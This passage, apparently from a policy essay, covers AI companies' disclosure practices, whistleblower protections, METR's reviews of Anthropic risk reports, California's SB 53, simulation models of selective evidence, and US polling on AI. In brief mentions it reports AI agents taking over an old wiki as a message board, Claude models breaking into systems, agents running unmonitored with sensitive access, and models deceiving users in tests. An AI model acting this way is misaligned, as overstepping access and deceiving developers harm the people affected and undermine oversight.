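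The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such reports.

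That same month, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Exposure seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than its competitors'. When the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

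California turned part of the letter into law in 2025 with SB 53, an act on the most advanced AI models. It requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage safety incidents. A salesperson or contractor who found evidence of the same danger would have to rely on older laws.

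### Scores and unpublished findings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, safety tests and the effects of their products. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed the least about training data, computing power and what happened once people were using their models.

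The fall in scores probably exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the researchers had rewritten the questions and added new companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index also scores whether a company disclosed a result, regardless of whether the result was alarming or dull. A low score therefore shows that outsiders lack information, but the missing information may not be bad news.

Suppressing particular findings would be more serious, but there is less public evidence of it. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was drifting from research into advocacy for its employer. OpenAI's chief strategy officer had told staff that a company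 deploying AI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects, and a spokesperson said that the economic team had widened its scope. Nobody has shown that OpenAI withheld a finished study, so this is weaker evidence of suppression than Meta's cancelled Project Mercury.

Some evidence also points to late disclosure. In September 2026, news came out that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes in Techdirt that OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier.

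How a company describes an incident also matters. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, criticised Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that the faulty set-up best explained the Claude break-ins and that they were not evidence of bad goals in the model. Anthropic later retreated from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. The letter is close to the reverse of Nelson's complaint, because Anthropic offered Congress an explanation before it had good grounds for one.

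### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Since 2026, a few outsiders have been able to compare what an AI company tells the public with what it knows privately. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and it has given METR fuller versions.

Anthropic said there was a very low risk that one of its models might automate research and development in any field, based partly on a staff survey. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

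The October review had a similar outcome for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

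The reviewers changed one judgement after reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They then thought Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the safeguards, even if nothing in it was false. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

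In November Anthropic redacted much more heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

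The private and public versions also described the speed-up differently. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so a figure below two was an honest best guess. But the public description left out how uncertain that guess was, which mattered more than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

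Anthropic has also published unflattering facts when it had no duty to, and Mowshowitz gives it credit for this in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August report disclosed, among other things, that agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies' redactions mostly made no difference to the conclusions.

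How reassuring the reviews are depends on METR's independence. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers were getting this access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has about 35 employees, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from the companies but uses their models for free, and some of its funding traces back to Anthropic investors.

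Gyges also accuses Amodei of bad faith, which the evidence doesn't support, and METR's published criticisms suggest that it isn't a compliant reviewer. The argument about power is stronger. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, however honest its staff are, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisor.

### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Companies give three main reasons for holding things back, and each is sound for some kinds of information.

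The best reason for AI companies to withhold information is to prevent misuse. Amodei says that Anthropic's trials of whether its models help people make biological weapons have had worrying results. Publishing the details could help an attacker, but companies could usually publish the overall result and the size of the effect without helping one.

Security is a good reason to hide the exact weaknesses of a monitoring system, but not to make the system look stronger in public than the company's private evidence suggests. A company can keep the examples secret and still write a summary that someone who had seen them would accept. The October review suggests that Anthropic's report fell short of this on monitoring.

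Trade secrets are the hardest to judge. Anthropic described its November redactions as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster development is dangerous, this protects the public as well as Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. Still, fear of competitors only justifies hiding information from competitors, not from a regulator who is bound to secrecy. Anthropic accepted this when it let METR read the material. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can publish a great deal and stay in business, although IBM isn't competing to build the most powerful model and has less to lose.

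None of these reasons covers OpenAI's exit agreements. A confidentiality clause already protects technical secrets, so a ban on criticism mainly protects a reputation.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Control over information affects lawmaking most when legislators say they will act only on strong evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. He said policy had to rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged the veto, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

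In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring evidence before regulating AI can be self-defeating. Companies decide which problems outsiders can study. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. If evidence is missing for these reasons, a legislature that waits for it may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should make companies produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

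They also print three calls for caution and invite readers to guess the source of each. The sources are a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and Lofgren's letter. The likeness is striking but proves little, because an honest sceptic and a paid one would use the same words. Researchers already had strong evidence in 1965 that smoking killed people, whereas nobody in 2024 had seen an AI model cause mass casualties.

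They make a more specific criticism of one rival article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They report that 5 of the 17 people who wrote it had industry ties that it did not disclose. The five included a Meta vice-president and founders of several AI firms. The article later added a general note about unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

People who want more evidence before AI is regulated make the serious argument that mistaken rules also do harm. Such rules may slow useful research, burden small firms or give other countries an advantage, and they are hard to repeal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that there is no past data for checking estimates of the risk from human-level AI, so a law based on such an estimate is based on a guess.

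Suppose a strict rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The rule pays for itself if the chance without it is above 2%. If that chance is 10%, going without the rule loses $4 billion a year on average. If it is 0.1%, having the rule wastes $950 million a year on average. People who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 0.1% will disagree about the rule, and neither side can show that the other is unreasonable.

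The same example favours a duty to disclose. If reporting costs $10 million a year, it only has to help legislators choose correctly between errors that cost 95 and 400 times as much, even if it prevents no disaster itself. Even *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* demands a high standard of evidence mainly for "highly committal" policy, and it calls for incident reporting and monitoring, although it doesn't say how regulators should respond. The remaining disagreement is over how long to wait before going further. Some of the 2024 arguments are also outdated, because critics then described the risks as hypothetical and by 2026 models had broken into real systems.

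### California's report and the law that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars for advice, and their group published the California report on frontier AI in June 2025. One of the three, Fei-Fei Li, was among the five people whose business ties Casper and colleagues had criticised, yet the report moved towards the critics' position. In it, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence should include forecasts, simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as well as harms that have already happened, and they recommended policies that generate evidence.

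They concluded from the tobacco industry that when only a company studies the harms of its product, it also controls when everyone else learns of them. They therefore proposed required publication, protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. They took no position on any particular bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of them has to:

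- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and then follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

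The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which equals 0.2% of the revenue at which most of the duties begin.

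The law has two main gaps. First, its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The first three Claude break-ins and the takeover of the German wiki probably fall outside it, although engineers often learn from near misses that a system is unsafe. Second, the law doesn't require an independent audit. It holds a company to a framework that the company writes itself, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Calvin accused Anthropic of doing this by writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and placed no binding limits on internal use. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility, and said it had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

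### Companies that warn

The main difference between tobacco and AI companies is that cigarette makers disputed that their product was dangerous at all, while several AI companies announce the danger but withhold the details. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. These examples don't settle whether the warnings also serve the companies' interests.

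Most large companies say much less. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% mentioned discrimination but only 15% mentioned misalignment. Almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities or a race that sacrifices safety, which were among the risks that a panel of 272 experts had judged most severe. The sample excluded several leading developers that were not publicly traded, including some that warn most prominently about AI risks.

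A general warning is also of limited use to legislators writing rules. They can read that AI may soon speed up its own development, and that one company's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold. To decide whether to require a pause, or what should trigger one, they would need the measurements behind that judgement, and Anthropic has removed most of the informative ones from the public record. The public had to find out whether cigarettes were dangerous, whereas AI companies' private knowledge mostly concerns how close the danger is and how well the safeguards work.

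## Models of how true but selected evidence misleads

Company files cannot show what people would have believed if, for example, the cigarette makers had not set up their research committee in the 1950s. Some philosophers of science therefore simulate small societies on a computer, where they can add or remove a propagandist and keep everything else the same. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) tests the cigarette makers' methods this way, and its propagandist often misleads people without ever lying.

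### A propagandist who passes on only real results

The model has two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small margin, but nobody in the model knows whether B is better or worse than A by that margin. A might be selling a product as it is, and B selling it with a safeguard that makes it slightly less harmful.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B test it a fixed number of times and share the result with their contacts. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policy makers run no tests. They start sceptical, with a belief in B between 0 and 50%, and hear from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result but shows policy makers only those in which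 B succeeded less than half the time.

Suppose ε is 0.05, so that B succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time. A success is then 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as likely if B is the better option, and a failure is less likely by the same factor. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^(successes − failures)

where the odds are the probability that B is better divided by the probability that it is worse.

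Suppose 20 scientists each run an honest study of 10 trials, and B really succeeds 55% of the time. Together they will see about 110 successes and 90 failures. A reader who starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. If this reader sees all the results, the odds grow by a factor of 1.22^20, or about 55, and the reader ends near 95%.

About a quarter of such studies point the wrong way by chance, with four successes or fewer, which gives the propagandist about five to pass on. If each has four successes and six failures, a reader who sees only those five studies counts ten more failures than successes. The reader's odds fall to about a seventh of what they were, which leaves a probability near 4%. Usually some of the five would have fewer than four successes and would mislead the reader a little more.

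People can be confused in this way without being stupid or being lied to. The scientists ran fair tests and published all of them, the propagandist quoted a selection of them accurately, and the reader did the arithmetic correctly.

In the full model, policy makers also hear from scientists directly. Ten honest studies typically bring ten more successes than failures, which exactly cancels the propagandist's five unfavourable studies, so a policy maker who hears from ten scientists stays at 25%. One who hears from all 20 reaches only about 71%, because the five unfavourable studies count twice, once from the scientists and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend the double counting by arguing that repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they reran the model without it, the propagandist had less influence, especially on policy makers who heard from many scientists.

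### What helps and hinders the propagandist

Larger studies starve the propagandist of material. With B still succeeding 55% of the time, the numbers are:

| Trials per study | Studies that point the wrong way | Expected number among 20 studies | Average surplus of successes over failures in one study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 13% | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | below 0.1% | 0.01 | 100 |

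With 1,000 trials per study, the propagandist would wait about 75 rounds for one usable result. A large misleading study is more convincing than a small one, but the honest evidence gains strength much faster as studies grow. With 100 trials per study, two randomly chosen studies would typically outweigh all three misleading ones.

A bigger difference between the options has a similar effect. If B succeeds 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-trial studies point the wrong way. The propagandist is most effective when the true effect is small and individual cases vary a lot, as they do in much of medicine.

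Universities make this worse by rewarding scientists for publishing often, which encourages small studies because they are quicker to finish. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies, or that scientists pool small ones before publishing. In the example, a single study of 200 trials would support the wrong conclusion only about 7% of the time.

Adding scientists may not help. Suppose the community grows from 20 to 40 while a policy maker keeps listening to the same ten. The propagandist now has about ten misleading studies to share, and the policy maker's confidence drops from 25% to about 4%. Policy makers are less easily misled if they consult a larger share of the scientists, but their time is limited.

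The cigarette makers also paid for research. Weatherall and colleagues model this as biased production, in which the propagandist runs honest trials but publishes only the unfavourable ones. The propagandist's best tactic is to make each study as small as possible. With 50 trials, five studies of ten trials each yield one or two usable results on average, enough to lower a reader's confidence from 25% to about 13%. Fifty studies of one trial each yield about 22 publishable failures, which lower it to below 1%.

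Biased production is often less effective than selective sharing, especially when the scientific community is large and the question is hard. Independent scientists then produce many misleading results at no cost to the company, and nobody can dismiss those results as company-funded. So requiring scientists to disclose their funding may be useful, but it would not reveal selective sharing.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman had found that scientists who share results with only a few colleagues take longer to agree but are more likely to be right, because one run of bad luck doesn't convince everybody at once. With a propagandist present, the delay can hurt the public. The scientists' results move policy makers towards the truth and the propagandist's selection moves them away, so extra time helps whichever influence is stronger. When B succeeds 55% of the time and each study has only five trials,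 policy makers do better if the scientists all share results and agree quickly, but when B succeeds 70% of the time and studies have 20 trials, a slower debate gives policy makers more time to learn. Michelini, Oso and colleagues report in a preprint on distorted evidence that if the distortion is severe, a long period of rival theories makes even the scientists more likely to settle on the wrong one.

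### Journalists who give both sides

Someone who doesn't intend to mislead can have much the same effect. From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice often meant giving each side roughly equal time. In another version of the model, policy makers get all their evidence from a journalist who follows this practice by reporting one result for B and one for A in each round.

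Their beliefs still move towards the truth, but slowly, because the results that favour the better option are only slightly stronger on average. With 20 ten-trial studies per round, a reader would need about 38 rounds of balanced reporting to go from 25% to 95% confidence in the better option. It would take about ten rounds if a journalist reported two results picked at random each time, and only one round if the journalist reported everything. In all the settings that Weatherall and colleagues tried, balanced reporting never left policy makers better informed than random selection did.

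Balanced reporting can help when coverage is already skewed. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) models journalists who exaggerate or report only extreme events. In the model, balance reduces the resulting errors on average because it pulls coverage back towards the middle. But when readers tend to ignore reports far from what they already believe, balance makes beliefs less accurate and can split the public into two camps, each learning from the half of the coverage that fitted its beliefs.

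Reporting only extreme events could split readers in the same way, even though every report was true. This applies to alarming stories as much as reassuring ones. Mohseni and colleagues also found a vicious circle. What counts as extreme or as a "side" depends on what the public thinks is normal, so a mistaken public view can skew the reporting that ought to correct it.

### Choosing scientists instead of results

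A company can also influence which evidence exists. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts from a medical disaster. In the 1970s, many cardiologists thought that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the irregular heartbeats stopped. This test took days or weeks instead of years and made the drugs look good.

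Drug companies funded the second group. Morganroth already believed in his method and did not change it for money, but the funding helped him publish many papers and gain influence over the field. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

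Holman and Bruner then built a model to test whether this could happen without anyone being corrupted. Their scientists use different methods, some of which make an inferior treatment look better than it is. A company funds extra trials by the scientists who use those methods. These scientists then produce more research, so they sway more colleagues and train more newcomers, who copy their methods. The community becomes much less likely to settle on the better treatment, even though the money itself doesn't change any scientist's mind. If every scientist uses the same method, the company can't favor some methods over others, and its money makes no difference.

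Public funding can make the problem worse. When a public agency in the model rewarded the most productive scientists, it mostly gave more money to those the company already favoured. The community did better when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging productivity. But even without a company, varied methods often led the simulated community to the wrong conclusion, so funding worsened an existing weakness.

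Funding patterns in social media research are consistent with this kind of selection. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* found that 10% of the authors accounted for 79% of all years of industry funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in top journals almost always had industry ties. But the data can't show whether the ties or the prominence came first, since companies may approach scientists who are already prominent.

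Funding can also steer attention to a different cause of the same harm. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, discuss Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise and obesity, much of which may be accurate. They compare its effect to learning about pollen when you can't stop sneezing. The sneezing raises the probability that you have a cold from 50% to about 65%, but news of a high pollen count lowers it again, because pollen already explains the sneezing. Similarly, a person who learns that inactivity causes obesity has less reason to blame sugary drinks. This inference is reasonable, but it misleads people if nobody promotes the research on sugar equally hard. Competing industries can both use this tactic. Sugar companies funded research on fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar.

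### Readers who know the source has an interest

The model assumes that policy makers interpret each result rationally but never ask why the propagandist sends them only bad news about B. Suppose instead that the reader in the first example knows that scientists ran 20 studies and that the propagandist passes on every unfavourable one. If B were the worse option, about ten studies would have gone against it. The propagandist found only five, which is good evidence that B is better. This reasoning raises the reader's confidence in B from 25% to about 95%, almost exactly the level that the full evidence supports.

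Real people fall in between. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which "senders" saw whether a hidden state was high or low, along with a set of grades that gave clues to it. They could show "receivers" only some of the grades and earned more if the receivers guessed high. Receivers who saw a single A put the chance of a high state at 82% on average when the sender had only one grade to show, and at 64% when the sender had picked from 50.

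The receivers therefore discounted selected evidence, but not enough. When senders chose from 50 grades, guesses were still about 10 to 12 points too high on average. Some senders avoided misleading people even though doing so was against their own interest. In one version, 17% of senders regularly declined to show their best grades when the state was low.

Receivers in the experiment also had an easier task than people do in real life, because they knew exactly how many grades the sender had. Someone reading a company's report on its product rarely knows how many studies the company could have cited. Requiring companies to publish a few results would do little to fix this, since Farina and colleagues found that senders with many grades to choose from almost never stayed silent. Requiring companies to register every study in advance would help more, because readers would then know how many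 there were.

Blanket distrust has its own risks. Weatherall and colleagues note that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can split a community into permanent camps. The policy makers in their model see the scientists' results but never learn what the scientists have concluded. Real people have more protection because they can ask an expert body to weigh all the evidence, as the Surgeon General did for smoking.

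Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, changed earlier models' assumptions about how scientists communicate by having simulated scientists exchange arguments. Industry either steered them towards uninformative experiments or released only the misleading findings from private research. Schöppl concludes that industry influence remains a plausible threat even under highly optimistic assumptions.

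### Which questions about AI fit the model

The model applies to questions that researchers can answer by counting outcomes over many similar cases, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, whether a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from one group more than another, or whether teenagers who talk to chatbots for hours become lonelier. For harms like these, a company could share the reassuring studies and a campaign group the alarming ones, without either misquoting anything. Developers also replace their AI models every few months, so studies of any one model will probably remain few and small, which makes selective sharing easier.

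Companies also often control the data and the design of the test, an advantage the model leaves out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical standard when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. Meta's studies with academics on possible political harms used a stricter one. In one of these studies, people who left Facebook were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The researchers did not count this effect as significant, but it would have met the well-being standard.

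The model does not fit human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. These events have never happened, so there are no successes and failures to count, and readers who apply Bayes' rule keep the odds they started with. Disagreements about such risks are mostly about theory, which historical comparisons are apt, and how far to trust experts' judgement. Campaigners and companies can also select among arguments and experts, but this model gives no way to calculate how far that would shift opinion.

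Safety tests fall between these cases. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its users in a test, but they disagree about how well that count predicts a catastrophe. Holman and Bruner's account is more useful here, because a test score may be as poor a proxy for disaster as a steady heartbeat was for survival. A company could favour researchers whose tests tend to produce reassuring scores, and a charity worried about AI could favour those whose tests tend to produce frightening ones, even if every researcher is sincere.

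### From a possible cause to an actual one

A model can show that selected evidence could mislead careful people, but not that it did so in a particular case. Weatherall and colleagues accept this, but they think the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to believe that the cigarette makers' strategy was an important cause of the long delay in regulation.

Cigarettes may fit the model poorly. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer so much that few large, honest studies would have missed it, and in the model a large effect leaves the propagandist with few misleading results to share. Tobacco companies may have benefited more from the research they promoted on other causes of lung disease. The model fits social media more closely, because scientists still dispute the size of the harm.

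## What surveys show the public knows, fears and wants

Surveys can show what people believe about AI, but seldom how they came to believe it. Testing the public-ignorance explanation means measuring four things separately: what people know, how worried they are, which rules they would support, and how much AI affects their votes. Someone may understand little about AI and still fear it, or favour a strict law and never think of it when voting.

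### What people know

Most Americans do not know how a chatbot produces its answers. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what ChatGPT does when it answers a question. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it predicts the next words from learned patterns. Another 45% thought it looked up an exact answer in a database, 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten replies, and 6% thought a human was writing back. A Pew Research Center quiz in December 2022 asked about six everyday uses of AI, such as spam filters and shopping recommendations, and 30% of adults identified all six.

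Some of these mistakes could affect how people judge the danger. A person who thinks a chatbot reads from a script has little reason to worry that its makers could lose control of it. Other mistakes are harmless, just as not knowing how an engine works doesn't stop people from sensibly favouring speed limits.

People seem to have a better idea of what AI can do. In a late 2025 YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, Anthropic (2026) found that 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. The figure was 44% for service and support, the lowest-rated of 14 workplace tasks.

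In August 2026 Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

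The 39% is probably a little too high. Depending on the question, 12 to 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the analysis left these answers out, according to Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study. Counting them would lower the 39% to 31 to 34%. The sample also came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it missed adults who do not use the internet. When the pollster repeated the question in September, the share rose to 44%.

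The staff's forecasts may be skewed, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to work at Anthropic, and employees gain if the company succeeds. But they also use the newest models every day. If they are right, the public has underestimated how soon both the benefits and the dangers will arrive. That ignorance would be serious, but AI companies would be partly to blame, because they hold the best measurements of how fast AI is improving.

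### What people fear

Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, when 10% were more excited. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed these surveys in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Much of the worry was that AI would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could control it.

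Polls from 2026 also show more worry than enthusiasm, although their questions are worded too differently to show a trend. A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is among the most reliable because NORC recruits its panel at random. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of over 7,300 adults that scored feeling about AI at 42 out of 100. Respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs.

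Most people worry about familiar harms more than about a loss of control. Anthropic gave respondents a list of 20 possible harms, and only three worried a majority: job loss (64%), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so the figures include a lot of mild concern.

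People also worry more about society than about themselves. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. In it, 71% saw AI as "concerning" or "a big threat", but only 27% were fairly or very worried that it would take their own job within two years, and 47% were not worried at all. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. This fits Caplan's view that voters think about what is good for society as well as for themselves.

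The US public is more worried than AI experts about jobs, the opposite of what we would expect if public ignorance explained inaction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the US public expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs. It also found that 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Nobody yet knows which group is right. But if the public is wrong about jobs, its mistake should increase the demand for rules, as its fear of nuclear power did.

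People who use AI more seem to fear it less, but they support regulation about as much as everyone else. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it at work. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home worried less about every harm the survey listed, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, about the same as the 71% of all respondents. Early adopters may be more optimistic to begin with, so the survey does not show that using AI reduces worry. It does suggest that support for regulation comes from more than fear of the unfamiliar.

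### What rules people want

Large majorities favour rules in nearly every poll, but the size of the majority depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by a think tank that supports stricter AI regulation. Many of its questions made people choose between two policies:

| Option A | Option B | Chose A | Chose B |
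|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

The ban on more powerful AI, which would last until research proved such systems safe, won 63% support when the alternative was no regulation but only 21% when the alternative was safety standards. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure. Together they suggest that most voters want some control over AI and would accept a ban if nothing milder were available.

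Respondents also strongly opposed pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state AI laws. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate it until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

Politicians who oppose strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. Change Research, a polling firm, put this trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though they were less keen than Democrats. Swartz gives no percentages for this question, so the majority may be slim. Voters also care about the race; in a survey a year earlier, a majority wanted to keep America's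 lead and slow China down.

Polls by organisations without a position on AI law found similar results. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer thought the same about competing with China.

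Support for government involvement in AI shrinks when the questions become more specific, so a politician who promises "regulation" will please more people than one who proposes a particular regulator. Although 71% of Anthropic's respondents wanted the government involved in AI, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%) were the only areas where a majority wanted it to have more than a minimal role. When people chose the three measures that would do most to make AI benefit humanity, 47% picked legal liability for harm, 29% picked independent watchdogs with real power and 27% picked slowing development for safety.

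Other countries show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that AI needs regulation ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

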